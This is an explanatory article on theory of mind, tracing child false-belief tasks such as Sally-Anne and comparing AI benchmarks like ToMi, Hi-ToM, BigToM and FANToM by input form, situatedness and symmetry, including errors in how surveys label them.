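# Theory-of-mind benchmarks for AI, compared by input, situatedness and symmetry

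## Theory of mind and how it is tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wants, knowledge, feelings and intentions, to oneself and others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. A person who sees a neighbour patting her pockets at the front door, and concludes that she thinks she has lost her keys, is using theory of mind. Psychologists began to study the ability in apes and young children in the late 1970s and early 1980s. AI researchers now look for it in large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers use benchmarks, which are collections of test items or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. According to *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), most of the recent benchmarks for theory of mind build on tests that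 psychologists devised for children.

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper about chimpanzees. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of a human actor struggling to get bananas that were out of reach. They froze each tape near the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, which Premack and Woodruff took to suggest that she understood what the actor wanted. They conceded that the experiment could not rule out that Sarah had met similar problems in her own life and simply picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence, and a similar concern applies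 to AI benchmarks today.

Another weakness of the chimpanzee test was that it didn't require Sarah to keep the actor's view of the world apart from her own. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a test can require this by having the subject predict behaviour from a mental state that differs from reality. The subject then has to use the mental state to predict correctly, because reasoning from the facts alone would give a different answer. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a task of this kind for children in 1983, and the false-belief task has dominated the field ever since.

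### Three false-belief tasks

The best-known version is the Sally-Anne task, as used by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). The experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. A typical wrong answer is the box, where the marble really is.

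Two control questions follow, one about where the marble is now and one about where it was at the start. A child who never noticed the move would also answer "basket", but without considering what Sally believes, and the question about the marble's present location detects this. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also ran a second round in which the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, to detect children who pointed at the box out of habit.

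Every child in the study answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers (average age about four and a half) and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both rounds, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children. All 16 autistic children who failed pointed to where the marble really was. Three-year-olds systematically make the same mistake. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, point out that a child who was guessing would name each of the two places about equally often.

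In the Smarties task, also known as the unexpected-contents task, the false belief comes from a misleading appearance. The experimenter shows the child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is inside. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to reveal pencils, closes it, and asks what another person who has not looked inside will think it contains. The correct answer is "Smarties", and the typical error is to say "pencils". Children generally pass at age four or five.

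*Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) studies a variant that tests how well children recall what they themselves thought before the tube was opened. The definition of theory of mind includes oneself, though most tests are about other people. *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) reports that this variant has the same logical structure as the version about another person, because in both the child reasons from the standpoint of someone who has seen only the outside of the tube. The Sally-Anne task needs one more assumption, that Sally keeps her belief until something changes it.

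The ice-cream-van task, which Perner and Wimmer published in 1985, tests whether a child understands what one person believes about another person's belief. John and Mary are in the park, where an ice-cream man says he will stay all afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then tells John that he is driving to the church instead. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. After hearing the story, the child answers the question "Where does John think Mary will go to buy ice cream?" The right answer is the park. The typical wrong answer is the church, where the van is and where Mary will actually go. Kyriakopoulou and Vosniadou (2020), in *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning*, added a comprehension question and asked the children to justify their answers, which makes a lucky guess easier to spot.

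None of these tasks is a pure measure of theory of mind. As Bloom and German stress, a false-belief task is hard even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, since the child must also follow the story and the question. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990 to separate these general demands from understanding beliefs. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball to the box, and the child must say where the ball will be in the picture. The events are nearly the same and the right answer is again the ball's old location, but it is recorded in a photograph instead of a belief. A child who passes the photograph task and fails the false-belief task probably has trouble with minds in particular.

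### Orders of belief

The order of a belief is the number of mental-state attributions nested inside one another. "Where is the marble?" is a zero-order question because it concerns only the world. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is first-order because answering it takes one attribution, to Sally. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. If B(Sally, p) means that Sally believes p, then a second-order belief has the form B(Anne, B(Sally, p)). A question of any order can concern a true belief or a false one. A good test includes both, because if every belief were false, a subject could score well by always naming the place where the object started.

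Beliefs of the third order and above count as higher-order. Kyriakopoulou and Vosniadou class the "double bluff" story as third-order. In it, a captured soldier tells the enemy where his army's tanks really are, expecting them to assume he is lying. Orders are hard to count at this level, and some researchers also count the thinker's own thought, which raises every number by one. People do not reason through many levels in any case. Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four are enough to make humans uncomfortable.

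Children usually pass second-order tasks between the ages of five and seven, a year or more after first-order ones, and psychologists disagree about why. Blackburn and colleagues describe the two main positions. Some psychologists think children must first grasp a new idea, that beliefs can be about beliefs, while others think the stories are simply longer and harder to keep track of. If the second position is right, higher-order questions in AI tests may measure the ability to keep track of a story more than the understanding of minds.

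Wrong answers can show how a child reasoned, provided that different kinds of reasoning lead to different answers. In the ice-cream story, "church" is ambiguous because the child may be reporting where the van is (zero-order) or where Mary will go (first-order). Arslan and colleagues used a story in which these two mistakes produce different answers. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, and Murat sees her through the window without her noticing. Later, when both are out of the room, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The child is then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is "drawer". "Toy box" is the first-order mistake, since Murat will actually look there, and "TV stand" is the zero-order mistake, since the chocolate is there. Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 83% were wrong, and of those wrong answers 65%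 were "toy box" and 29% were "TV stand". Most wrong answers therefore took account of what Murat believed, but not of what Ayla thought he believed.

### Seven kinds of mental state

Theory of mind covers more than belief. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) collected 220 measures from studies that included children under six, 830 studies in all. It groups the 39 abilities they test into seven categories, a scheme called Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS). AI researchers have since adopted ATOMS to describe their own benchmarks. The child tests below all come from this inventory.

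| Category | What the subject must work out | Everyday example | A child test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | What someone takes to be true | A colleague waits in an empty room because nobody told her that the meeting had moved | Sally-Anne task |
| Intentions | What someone has set out to do | A man with full arms nudges a door with his foot, trying to open it | Behavioural re-enactment: the child watches an adult try and fail to do something, and passes by completing the action |
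| Desires | What someone wants or likes | A woman who hates liquorice buys it for a brother who loves it | Yummy-yucky task: the child must give an adult the food that the adult likes, not the one the child prefers |
| Emotions | What someone feels | A runner-up smiles for the cameras but is disappointed | Appearance and reality of emotions: the child must recognise that a story character is hiding a feeling |
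| Knowledge | What information someone has or lacks | A man explains an office joke to a new colleague who was not there | See-know task: the child judges whether someone who has not looked inside a box knows what it holds |
| Percepts | What someone can see, hear or otherwise sense from where they are | A girl turns a photograph round so that her friend across the table can see it | Picture identification: the child says which side of a two-sided card an adult sitting opposite can see |
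| Non-literal communication | What someone means, when the words say something else | "Lovely weather", in a downpour | Strange Stories: the child explains why a character said something untrue, for instance as a joke or a white lie |

Beaudoin and colleagues deliberately excluded some related skills from ATOMS, including reading a mood from a face or tone of voice, and empathy in the sense of catching another person's feeling. This boundary is debatable. ATOMS has a category for percepts, but Baron-Cohen and colleagues argued that a child can solve tasks about what another person sees by spatial skill alone, without attributing any belief.

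Benchmark labels often treat belief and knowledge as the same thing, but a person can believe something false and cannot know it. A person can also lack knowledge without being wrong, as Sally would if she had never seen where the marble was. A see-know test requires only the judgement that someone is uninformed, while the Sally-Anne task also requires working out what they mistakenly believe. The ice-cream story can support both kinds of question. "Does Mary know the van is at the church?" is about knowledge, and "Where does John think Mary will go?" is about belief.

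The other pair is desire and intention. In *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) distinguish them by commitment. A desire is a motivational state that need not commit a person to anything, while an intention is a choice with commitment, usually tied to concrete actions. Someone offered a second slice of cake may want both to eat it and to lose weight, but can act on only one of these desires. People also intend things they do not desire, such as a visit to the dentist. The term "goal", which is common in AI research, does not fit clearly into either category, and Chen and colleagues had to decide to count the goals in two video benchmarks as intentions. Ma and colleagues criticise most benchmarks for mixing several mental states without saying clearly which one they target, so a benchmark's label is best checked against the question the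 tested system has to answer.

### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark starts from a situation, which includes who is present, what happens and who notices it. A few sentences can describe the situation in the Sally-Anne task, but a cartoon, a video or a simulated room can also show it. A question-answering benchmark presents the situation in a prompt, the input a model receives before it answers. The prompt usually contains the story, a question and instructions about the form of the answer. An interactive benchmark instead uses an environment, such as a game board or a simulated building, where the system can change what happens next by moving, acting or sending messages.

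Tests also differ in the kind of response they require. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists the main formats: choosing among given options, answering true or false, giving a short answer, completing a sentence, writing at length, drawing an inference, and working with other agents on a shared task. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark but give little evidence of how the model reached them. Free text gives more evidence but needs a judge. Some researchers use another language model as the judge, though Chen and colleagues caution that it may be only as good as its own theory of mind.

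Scoring rules can change a model's score a great deal. Some benchmarks score each question separately, while others count a story as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly, including control questions. If a story has six questions and a model answers each correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all six right in only 53% of stories (0.9 to the sixth power). If each question has two options, random guessing scores 50% when questions are scored separately and under 2% when all six must be right. Percentages from different benchmarks therefore cannot be compared without knowing each benchmark's scoring rule and chance level.

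A human baseline, the score that people reach on the same items, helps interpret a model's score. If a model scores 80% and people score 95%, the model still falls short of human performance. If people also score 80%, the remaining items may be ambiguous or wrong.

Passing a child's theory-of-mind test does not show the same thing about a language model as it does about a child. Ma and colleagues warn that a model's training text can include the studies that describe the tests, so a model may have read about the Sally-Anne task, which a four-year-old almost certainly has not. A model may also rely on surface patterns that yield the right answer without any reasoning about minds. Evidence for the tests is limited even in children. Beaudoin and colleagues found only ten measures for which researchers had tested and shown a link between scores and social ability. Sarıtaş and colleagues describe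 a dispute between two psychologists over what it means when a model passes. Michal Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid, and a model that passes them has theory of mind, or the tests need rethinking for everyone. Tomer Ullman answered that one can accept the tests as valid for people and still doubt that a machine that passes them has theory of mind. Ullman's position seems more reasonable, since evidence that a test works in one population rarely shows that it works in a very different one. Failing a test is also hard to interpret, because a model can fail due to the wording of a story or the required answer format rather than an inability to reason about other minds.

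## How benchmarks are classified by input, role and reciprocity

In December 2023 Ma and colleagues published a table comparing 21 theory-of-mind benchmarks by the form of the input, whether the tested system watches or acts, and whether other agents reason about that system in return. They were reacting to the dominance of written stories. They regard a story followed by a question as a poor substitute for the psychologists' method of placing a person in a particular physical or social setting and recording the response.

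### The 2023 table

The table's task column shows what the tested system has to do. In 11 of the 21 benchmarks it draws an inference, in six it answers questions, and in two it writes free text. In SymmToM, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment (multi-agent reinforcement learning). The task entry for the remaining benchmark is blank.

Two columns describe the input. One gives the source of any text, which can be a person, an AI model or a template (a fixed sentence pattern that a program fills in with names and places). The other gives any non-linguistic material, which can be a cartoon, photographs, a flat grid of squares or a three-dimensional simulation.

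Situatedness has three levels: none, passive perceiver and active interactor. Ma and colleagues rate it separately for the physical and the social setting, since a system may be shown objects but no other agents, or a conversation but no physical surroundings. They count a benchmark as symmetric if the tested system shares a setting and interacts with other agents that have theory of mind. The remaining columns cover the seven kinds of mental state.

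| Design choice | Benchmarks out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Input | Text alone 12; some non-linguistic input 9 (flat grid 3, 3D simulation 3, cartoon 2, photographs 1) |
| Physical situatedness | None 6; perceiver only 12; interactor 3 |
| Social situatedness | None 10; perceiver only 6; interactor 5 |
| Symmetry | Symmetric 3; not symmetric 18 |

Ma and colleagues gave the same totals on a conference poster, but divided the nine non-linguistic benchmarks into five "visual" ones and four "environments", whereas the labels in the table would give three and six. They probably counted BIB and AGENT, which show films of simulated scenes, as visual. So the label "3D simulation" doesn't distinguish between watching a simulation and being inside one.

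The table also shows which choices occur together. Nine benchmarks have only a physical setting, five have only a social one, six have both and one has neither. The three benchmarks with physical interaction are also the only symmetric ones, and all take place in simulated worlds. If models did badly on them, we could not tell from the table whether the cause was the simulated world, the need to act or the presence of other minds. A benchmark with physical action but no partner that reasons about the tested system would help separate these causes. Watch-And-Help (2020), which is not in the table, is one such benchmark. In it, an agent watches a demonstration, infers the goal and then helps a simulated person reach it in a new home.

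None of the 12 text benchmarks in the table is symmetric, but a text benchmark could be in principle. Two chatbots bargaining by message could each infer the other's goals and knowledge.

These counts cover only part of the research, because Ma and colleagues mostly included work that explicitly targets theory of mind or hidden mental states. They left out the large separate literatures on recognising emotions and classifying intentions. Sarıtaş and colleagues gathered their evidence differently and found an even stronger tilt towards text. Of the 58 papers they reviewed, 49 ran experiments on large language models, and only 5 of those 49 went beyond text. The experiments were narrow in other ways, with 42 of the 49 papers testing at least one GPT model and only 17 comparing models with people on the same task. The figure of 5 in 49 probably overstates the tilt for AI as a whole, because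 their search required papers to mention large language models and so would tend to miss research on systems that learn from grids or films without using language.

### Rules for perceivers and interactors

Ma and colleagues did not state what makes a system a perceiver or an interactor. Sarıtaş and colleagues noticed this when they roughly doubled the length of the table, and they inferred explicit rules from the existing labels.

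| Setting | Perceiver | Interactor |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Can perceive the surroundings, such as where objects are | Can move around or handle objects |
| Social | Receives information about social circumstances, such as emotions, plans or conversations | Engages with people or other agents by producing actions |

They illustrate the rules with several benchmarks. A set of inference problems that Michael Cohen published in 2021 has no situatedness, because the model has no scene to observe and nobody to interact with. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first. An item of this kind might pair "Anne knows that the shop is shut" with "The shop is shut", which follows. If "thinks" replaced "knows", it would not follow.

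Sarıtaş and colleagues classify the model as a physical perceiver in Hi-ToM, a set of stories that go beyond second-order beliefs. The model learns which objects are in a room and where they move, but it cannot touch anything. They classify it as both a social perceiver and a social interactor in COKE, a collection of more than 45,000 chains that link a social situation to a person's likely thoughts, actions and feelings. The model receives the situation and has to generate the rest of the chain. They give SymmToM every label. Its agents move around a grid, observe one another and communicate, and they call it symmetric because the other agents can act too.

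Hi-ToM does not quite fit the rules. Sarıtaş and colleagues give it no social label because, they say, moving about and handling objects are not complex enough to count as social. But some Hi-ToM stories also contain private conversations and lies. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which Alice privately tells Bob that a box contains sweets when it contains toys. A model that reads this story receives information about a conversation, which is enough to make it a social perceiver under the rule.

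The two papers also describe symmetry differently. Ma and colleagues required the other agents to have theory of mind, but Sarıtaş and colleagues dropped this condition and kept only mutual interaction. Under the looser description, a game against an opponent that follows a fixed script would be symmetric. SymmToM fits both descriptions, so it doesn't illustrate the difference.

"Perceiver" is also a loose term for a model that reads a story. In Hi-ToM, the model reads about a room rather than seeing one, usually from the standpoint of an all-knowing narrator. The label indicates that the test's content is physical, but only the input column shows whether the model had to perceive anything.

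### One event in four versions

The Sally-Anne scene can show what each design choice adds. In it, Anne moves Sally's marble from the basket to the box while Sally is away.

Written as a story, the scene takes about four sentences, and the model must then say where Sally will look. To answer, it must infer from Sally's absence that she didn't see the move, and distinguish her belief from the facts. The writer has already selected the events that matter and put them in order, so the model doesn't have to. Ma and colleagues point out that such stories describe events at a high level, such as a character entering a kitchen, and leave out most of the spatial layout and the way people move.

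In a video, no sentence reports that Sally has left. The model has to recognise her when she comes back, remember the marble once it is hidden in the box, and judge from the door and the direction of her gaze what she could have seen. If Sally pauses in the doorway with a clear view of the box, the right answer changes from the basket to the box. A writer would have to spell this out, and Ma and colleagues remark that text tests about who can see what often amount to handling negations in the prompt. But a model can also fail on video by mistaking the box for the basket, even if it reasons perfectly about Sally, so the control question, which asks where the marble is now, matters more than it does in the story.

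The tested system could instead be a household robot in the room that watched Anne move the marble. When Sally comes back wanting to play, the robot has to notice, without being asked, that her belief matters, choose what to do about it and act before she reaches the basket. It sees the room from one place, so it could have missed the move. Its actions also change the beliefs it has to track. If it tells Sally about the box, it ends her false belief, and if it tidies the marble away while she is out, it creates a new one.

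This version is hard to score because a robot that always announces where the marble is will help Sally without considering what she believes. The designer has to make the best action depend on her belief. Suppose a round is worth 10 points, each message deducts 1, a search in the wrong place deducts 4, and Sally secretly saw the move in half of the rounds. A robot that always speaks averages 9 points, one that never speaks averages 8, and one that speaks only when Sally is mistaken averages 9.5. The last robot beats the one that always speaks by only half a point, so a high score in a test like this could be weak evidence of theory of mind.

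In the last version, Sally also reasons about the robot. She knows that it usually warns her when something has moved. If it stays silent, she may conclude that the marble is still in the basket, or that the robot did not see what happened. Silence can therefore mislead her, whereas in the previous version it only left her without help. The robot needs to consider whether Sally thinks it saw the move, which is a second-order question in which the robot is one of the two minds. The best action depends on how Sally interprets it, and her view of the robot can change from round to round, so this version can't use a fixed answer key.

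If Sally is a program that goes to the basket unless it receives a message, the test reverts to the previous version. A transcript of a single round might look the same in both cases. Whether a test is symmetric therefore depends on how the partner works, and an observer can't always tell that from the partner's behavior.

The choices of input, role and reciprocity can vary independently, so the four versions don't form a single progression. For example, two systems could play the last version entirely through text messages. A film of the Sally-Anne scene may require less reasoning about minds than the written story of Murat and Ayla's chocolate, where the child had to work out what Ayla thought Murat believed.

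### Where the labels break down

Ma and colleagues write that only three of their 21 benchmarks treat the tested model as an active agent, but their table marks five as social interactors: SymmToM, MindCraft, CPA, COKE and G4C. The two counts can be reconciled, because the text describes an active agent as one that perceives a physical and social context, communicates with others and acts on its environment to complete a task. COKE and G4C lack the physical part. They involve a weaker kind of activity that the count of three leaves out, and they also differ from each other.

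In COKE the model writes down what a person in some situation might think, do or feel. Nobody in the situation receives this text and nothing happens next, so it is hard to see what the model interacts with. G4C is more plausibly interactive. It is drawn from the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and the model plays the Dungeon Master, who describes the world and guides the players. It has to produce guidance that leads a player towards a particular action. Ma and colleagues elsewhere describe this role as that of a speaker with a listener. Such one-way influence falls between answering questions about people and dealing with them, so neither "perceiver" nor "interactor" describes it well.

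A bigger problem is that the table labels MindCraft and CPA as physical and social interactors and as symmetric, although their task is inference. MindCraft contains records of pairs of people building things together in the computer game Minecraft, with information about what each player believed as the game went on. The players interacted and modelled each other, but the tested system makes predictions about them from the records and cannot affect the game, which is already over. Sarıtaş and colleagues changed MindCraft's task to multi-agent collaboration but left CPA's as inference, so two datasets from overlapping teams now have different task labels.

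The labels would be more consistent if they always described the tested system at the time of scoring. By that rule, the system is a passive perceiver of other people's symmetric interaction in MindCraft and CPA, and a passive perceiver that writes its answers in COKE. Only SymmToM remains a clear case of an active interactor and of symmetry, with G4C as a borderline case of activity. The field in 2023 then looks much worse than the figure "three of 21" implies. MindCraft is still valuable because records of real collaboration contain misunderstandings that a story writer might not think of, but such records can't show whether a model would notice a misunderstanding in time to repair it.

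One row of the table wrongly credits ToMi, a widely used set of false-belief stories, to Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018). The body of the same paper correctly credits it to Le and colleagues (2019). The 2018 dataset is ToM-bAbi, which Chen and colleagues list separately. Le and colleagues built ToMi to remove patterns that let a model answer ToM-bAbi questions without reasoning about beliefs, so a reader who follows the table's citation will find the weaker test. Sarıtaş and colleagues corrected several entries when they extended the table, but not this one.

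#### Grids, recordings and "situated" characters

A grid world written out as text is hard to classify by input. In a sample item from the pilot test that accompanied the 2023 table, the prompt lists coordinates for a key and a box, draws the walls and the agent with letters and symbols, and gives the agent's last five moves. The model must choose the agent's next action from three options. If input modality means the form in which the situation reaches the tested system, this is a text benchmark. The model is a passive perceiver because it cannot move anything in the grid. The item still requires spatial reasoning that the Sally and Anne story does not, because the model has to work out from the coordinates that the agent is heading for the box.

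"Grid world" describes a setting, which can be presented in any form. The pilot uses a written grid, GridToM (2025) shows grid worlds as video with accompanying text, and the agents in SymmToM move about in one. Survey classifications sometimes conflict because they don't separate the setting from the input the language model receives. Sarıtaş and colleagues classify a search-and-rescue game, in which teams of three agents find and defuse coloured bombs, as a two-dimensional grid with no text. Liu and colleagues list what appears to be the same game as text, and Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls it a cooperative text game.

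Recorded interaction causes a similar confusion about role. *SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test models on recorded sessions in which AI agents cooperate with or obstruct one another in Minecraft. Some questions include images from one agent's point of view, which makes the test feel like taking part, even though the sessions are already over. A first-person view limits what the model can know, which a narrator's story does not usually do, but it doesn't let the model influence what happens next.

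The word "situated" can mislead in the same way. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) tests theory of mind in "situated social interactions", where groups of up to four characters move and talk. "Situated" describes the characters, not the tested model, which receives one of 6,000 questions about them.

### How later surveys sort the same benchmarks

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly use fewer distinctions. Chen and colleagues separate story-based benchmarks from interactive ones, and text-only benchmarks from multimodal ones, which combine text with images, video or other material. This is easier to apply than the 2023 scheme and captures the biggest differences, but the interactive class is very mixed. It includes SymmToM, whose agents act, alongside MindCraft, G4C and the 2023 grid-world pilot, in which a model picks a letter from a list. A low score for "interactive" benchmarks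 as a group would therefore be almost impossible to interpret.

Liu and colleagues write about embodied AI, meaning systems such as robots that act in the physical world. They list 26 benchmarks and record each one's modality, whether it is interactive, and whether it is expandable, which seems to mean that its makers can use a program to generate more items. Eighteen of the 26 use text alone, and only six count as interactive. Four of those six are text benchmarks, so interactivity is less closely linked to visual input than it was in the 2023 table.

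Some of their labels are doubtful, though. They mark SoMi-ToM as interactive despite its multiple-choice questions. They mark NOPA as not interactive, although it has a robot in a virtual home infer a person's goal as the person works and adjust its help accordingly. Going by their own descriptions, these two labels seem to be swapped. They do classify COKE as not interactive, which fits what a model does in COKE better than the 2023 label does. They have no column for symmetry, so their table doesn't distinguish a partner that follows a fixed plan from one that reasons about the tested system.

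Cuzzolin sorts benchmarks by data type into language, video and multimodal, and other data. Of the 37 entries in his summary table, 22 are verbal. This scheme helps people find tests that a particular system can take as input, but it is less useful for comparing what the tests demand. MindCraft falls under "other data" and SoMi-ToM under video and multimodal data, although both record Minecraft players and require the tested system only to make judgements about them.

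The table below sets the labels next to what the tested system does in five of the disputed cases.

| Benchmark | Ma and colleagues or Sarıtaş and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Cuzzolin | What the tested system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Text; physical perceiver | Text; not interactive | Language | Answers questions about stories |
| COKE | Text; social perceiver and interactor | Text; not interactive | Knowledge graph, under "other data" | Writes a person's likely thoughts, actions and feelings |
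| MindCraft | 3D simulation and text; interactor; symmetric | Not listed | Other data | Predicts what human players know from records of their games |
| Search-and-rescue game | Flat grid; interactor; symmetric | Text; interactive | A text game, not listed as a benchmark | Moves, acts and exchanges messages in a team |
| SoMi-ToM | Not listed | Video, images and text; interactive | Video and multimodal | Answers multiple-choice questions about recordings |

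A survey's conclusion can depend on which benchmarks it lists. Cuzzolin concludes that all the benchmarks he reviews are static, and that none involves active learning or continual updating from experience. This is a fair description of most of his entries, and a useful corrective to titles that suggest "interaction". But he leaves SymmToM and the search-and-rescue game off his list of benchmarks, and discusses them earlier in the paper as approaches to building machine theory of mind. In both, a system's actions change what happens next. Such environments can be used for training as well as testing, so they are easy to classify as methods, and a survey that classifies them that way will undercount active tests.

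## Benchmarks that use written stories and conversations

Text benchmarks outnumber all others in the surveys above, probably because text is easy to produce and score. Anyone who builds one needs to know the right answers to thousands of questions. They also need to stop a model from reaching those answers by an easier route than working out what the characters believe, which researchers have had less success in doing.

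### Stories from templates

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced ToMi, which uses a program to write the stories so that the answers are sure to be right. The program fills a few fixed sentence patterns with names, rooms, objects and containers. A story in this style might read: "Emma entered the porch. Oliver entered the porch. The melon is in the red box. Emma exited the porch. Oliver moved the melon to the green crate." If the question is where Emma will look for the melon, the answer is the red box.

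As the program adds each sentence to a story, it updates a record of what every character believes. Each story comes with questions about where the object is now, where it was at the start, where each character will look for it, and where one character thinks another will look. The program takes the answers from its record. It also inserts distractor sentences that don't affect the answers.

Combining these sentences at random would produce a poor test. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, generated random stories from the three actions that ToMi uses (entering, leaving and moving an object). Depending on the number of people and moves, only 13% to 32% of the stories had even one question whose answer depended on which character it was about. To avoid this, Le and colleagues' program rejects stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order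 false-belief stories. Le and colleagues had also shown that biases in the data let a model solve earlier tests, and the balance guards against these too.

*HI-TOM* (2023) extends the template method to fourth-order beliefs. Each story has one question for every order from zero to four. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), each question has 15 answer options, so guessing scores about 7%. For example, Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora are in a kitchen with a hat in a box. Anna moves the hat to a drawer and leaves, then Ben moves it to a basket and leaves, then Carl moves it to a bag and leaves. The hat is in the bag (zero-order). Ben thinks it is in the basket (first-order), and Carl thinks Ben thinks it is in the basket (second-order). Dora thinks Carl thinks Ben thinks Anna thinks it is in the drawer (fourth-order).

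A model can answer the fourth-order question without nesting one belief inside another if everyone in the room sees each move and who else is there, and nobody mentions the hat afterwards. The answer at any order is then wherever the hat went in the last move that all the named people saw together, regardless of the order of the names. This rule fails once characters can talk in private. If Carl later phones Anna and tells her about the bag, Anna's belief changes, but Ben's idea of what Anna believes does not. Hi-ToM stories include private messages and lies, which probably do more than the high-order questions to make it a test of nested belief.

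### Templates that a language model fills in

ToMi's stories are stilted. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces BigToM, a benchmark designed to have more natural stories without losing control of the answers. The researchers started from a causal diagram in which what people perceive shapes what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together lead them to act. They turned the diagram into a list of slots, such as the person's goal, an event that changes the situation, and whether the person notices it. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each slot, and the researchers combined these sentences into stories.

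In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The true-belief version adds that Noor sees the swap, and the false-belief version adds that she does not. The model must say which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher. The right answer is almond milk in the true-belief version and oat milk in the false-belief version. In a control version, an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play, replaces the swap.

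The same slots also produce harder questions. To predict what Noor will do next, the model first has to infer her belief. In the hardest version, the story includes what Noor does but not whether she saw the swap, so the model has to infer her belief from her action. GPT-4 filled the template 200 times, and each filled template yields 25 versions, for a total of 5,000 items.

People also find it difficult to work backwards from an action to a belief. They scored 82% when the belief was true and 72% when it was false. In one item, a pearl diver called Mei dives for an oyster that an octopus has already opened and found empty. According to the answer key, Mei still believes there is a pearl inside. This is the most likely explanation for her dive, but she could also be diving to check. A model that scored 100% on such items would match the answer key more often than people do.

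*OpenToM* (2024) uses language models for more of the writing. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 596 of its narratives from prepared plots, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote another 100 that are about two and a half times as long. Chen and colleagues consider its main novelty to be characters whose personalities and intentions explain their actions. Some questions are also about emotions. Every story still has two roles, a person who moves something and a person who observes, and each question has two or three possible answers.

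### Conversations in which people leave and return

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built *FANToM* from conversations rather than stories because, they argue, a narrator tends to give away what each character knows. In one conversation, Kailey leaves to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her new dog is a golden retriever. Kailey then comes back and the talk moves on. The model reads the whole conversation and is asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is; the correct answer is that she does not know.

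To produce such conversations, Kim and colleagues had an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, write small talk among two or three people about a topic such as pets. At each change of subtopic, they picked someone at random to leave or rejoin, for a reason taken from a list of 64. When a character returned, the researchers prompted the model not to repeat what that person had missed. GPT-4 then listed the information shared during the absence and wrote questions about it. It answered each question twice, first from the part of the conversation that the absent person missed and then from the part that the person heard. The second answer is the correct one. The researchers removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that crowd workers marked as wrong. The finished benchmark has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations.

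By design, the incorrect answer shares more words with the conversation than the correct answer does. A model that matches words will therefore do worse than one that guesses. InstructGPT chose the correct answer only 17.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it had written the conversations.

Each piece of missed information comes with several kinds of question. The model has to say what Kailey believes, list everyone who knows the breed, and answer yes or no to whether each person knows it. All of these depend on working out who heard what. Some questions are second-order, such as what David thinks Kailey believes, but the models did no worse on these than on first-order questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 67% on second-order questions and 64% on first-order ones. David heard about the dog and knows that Kailey was away, so the first-order and second-order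 questions about her belief have the same answer.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

Sclar and colleagues' ExploreToM generates new stories and keeps the ones that a chosen model does badly on, because a fixed set of stories gets easier as models improve. A language model first suggests a setting, with characters, rooms, an object, containers and topics of conversation. The story is a sequence of actions from a small formal language. Each action is a rule that updates the state of the world, what each person believes about it, and what each person believes about everyone else's beliefs. For instance, if Beth leaves the kitchen, the people in the kitchen believe she has left, while people elsewhere still believe she is there.

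The action language also allows one-sided observation, where someone watches an action in secret or misses it by looking at a phone without the others noticing. The people present are then wrong about who saw what, so the simple rule that solves silent Hi-ToM stories doesn't work.

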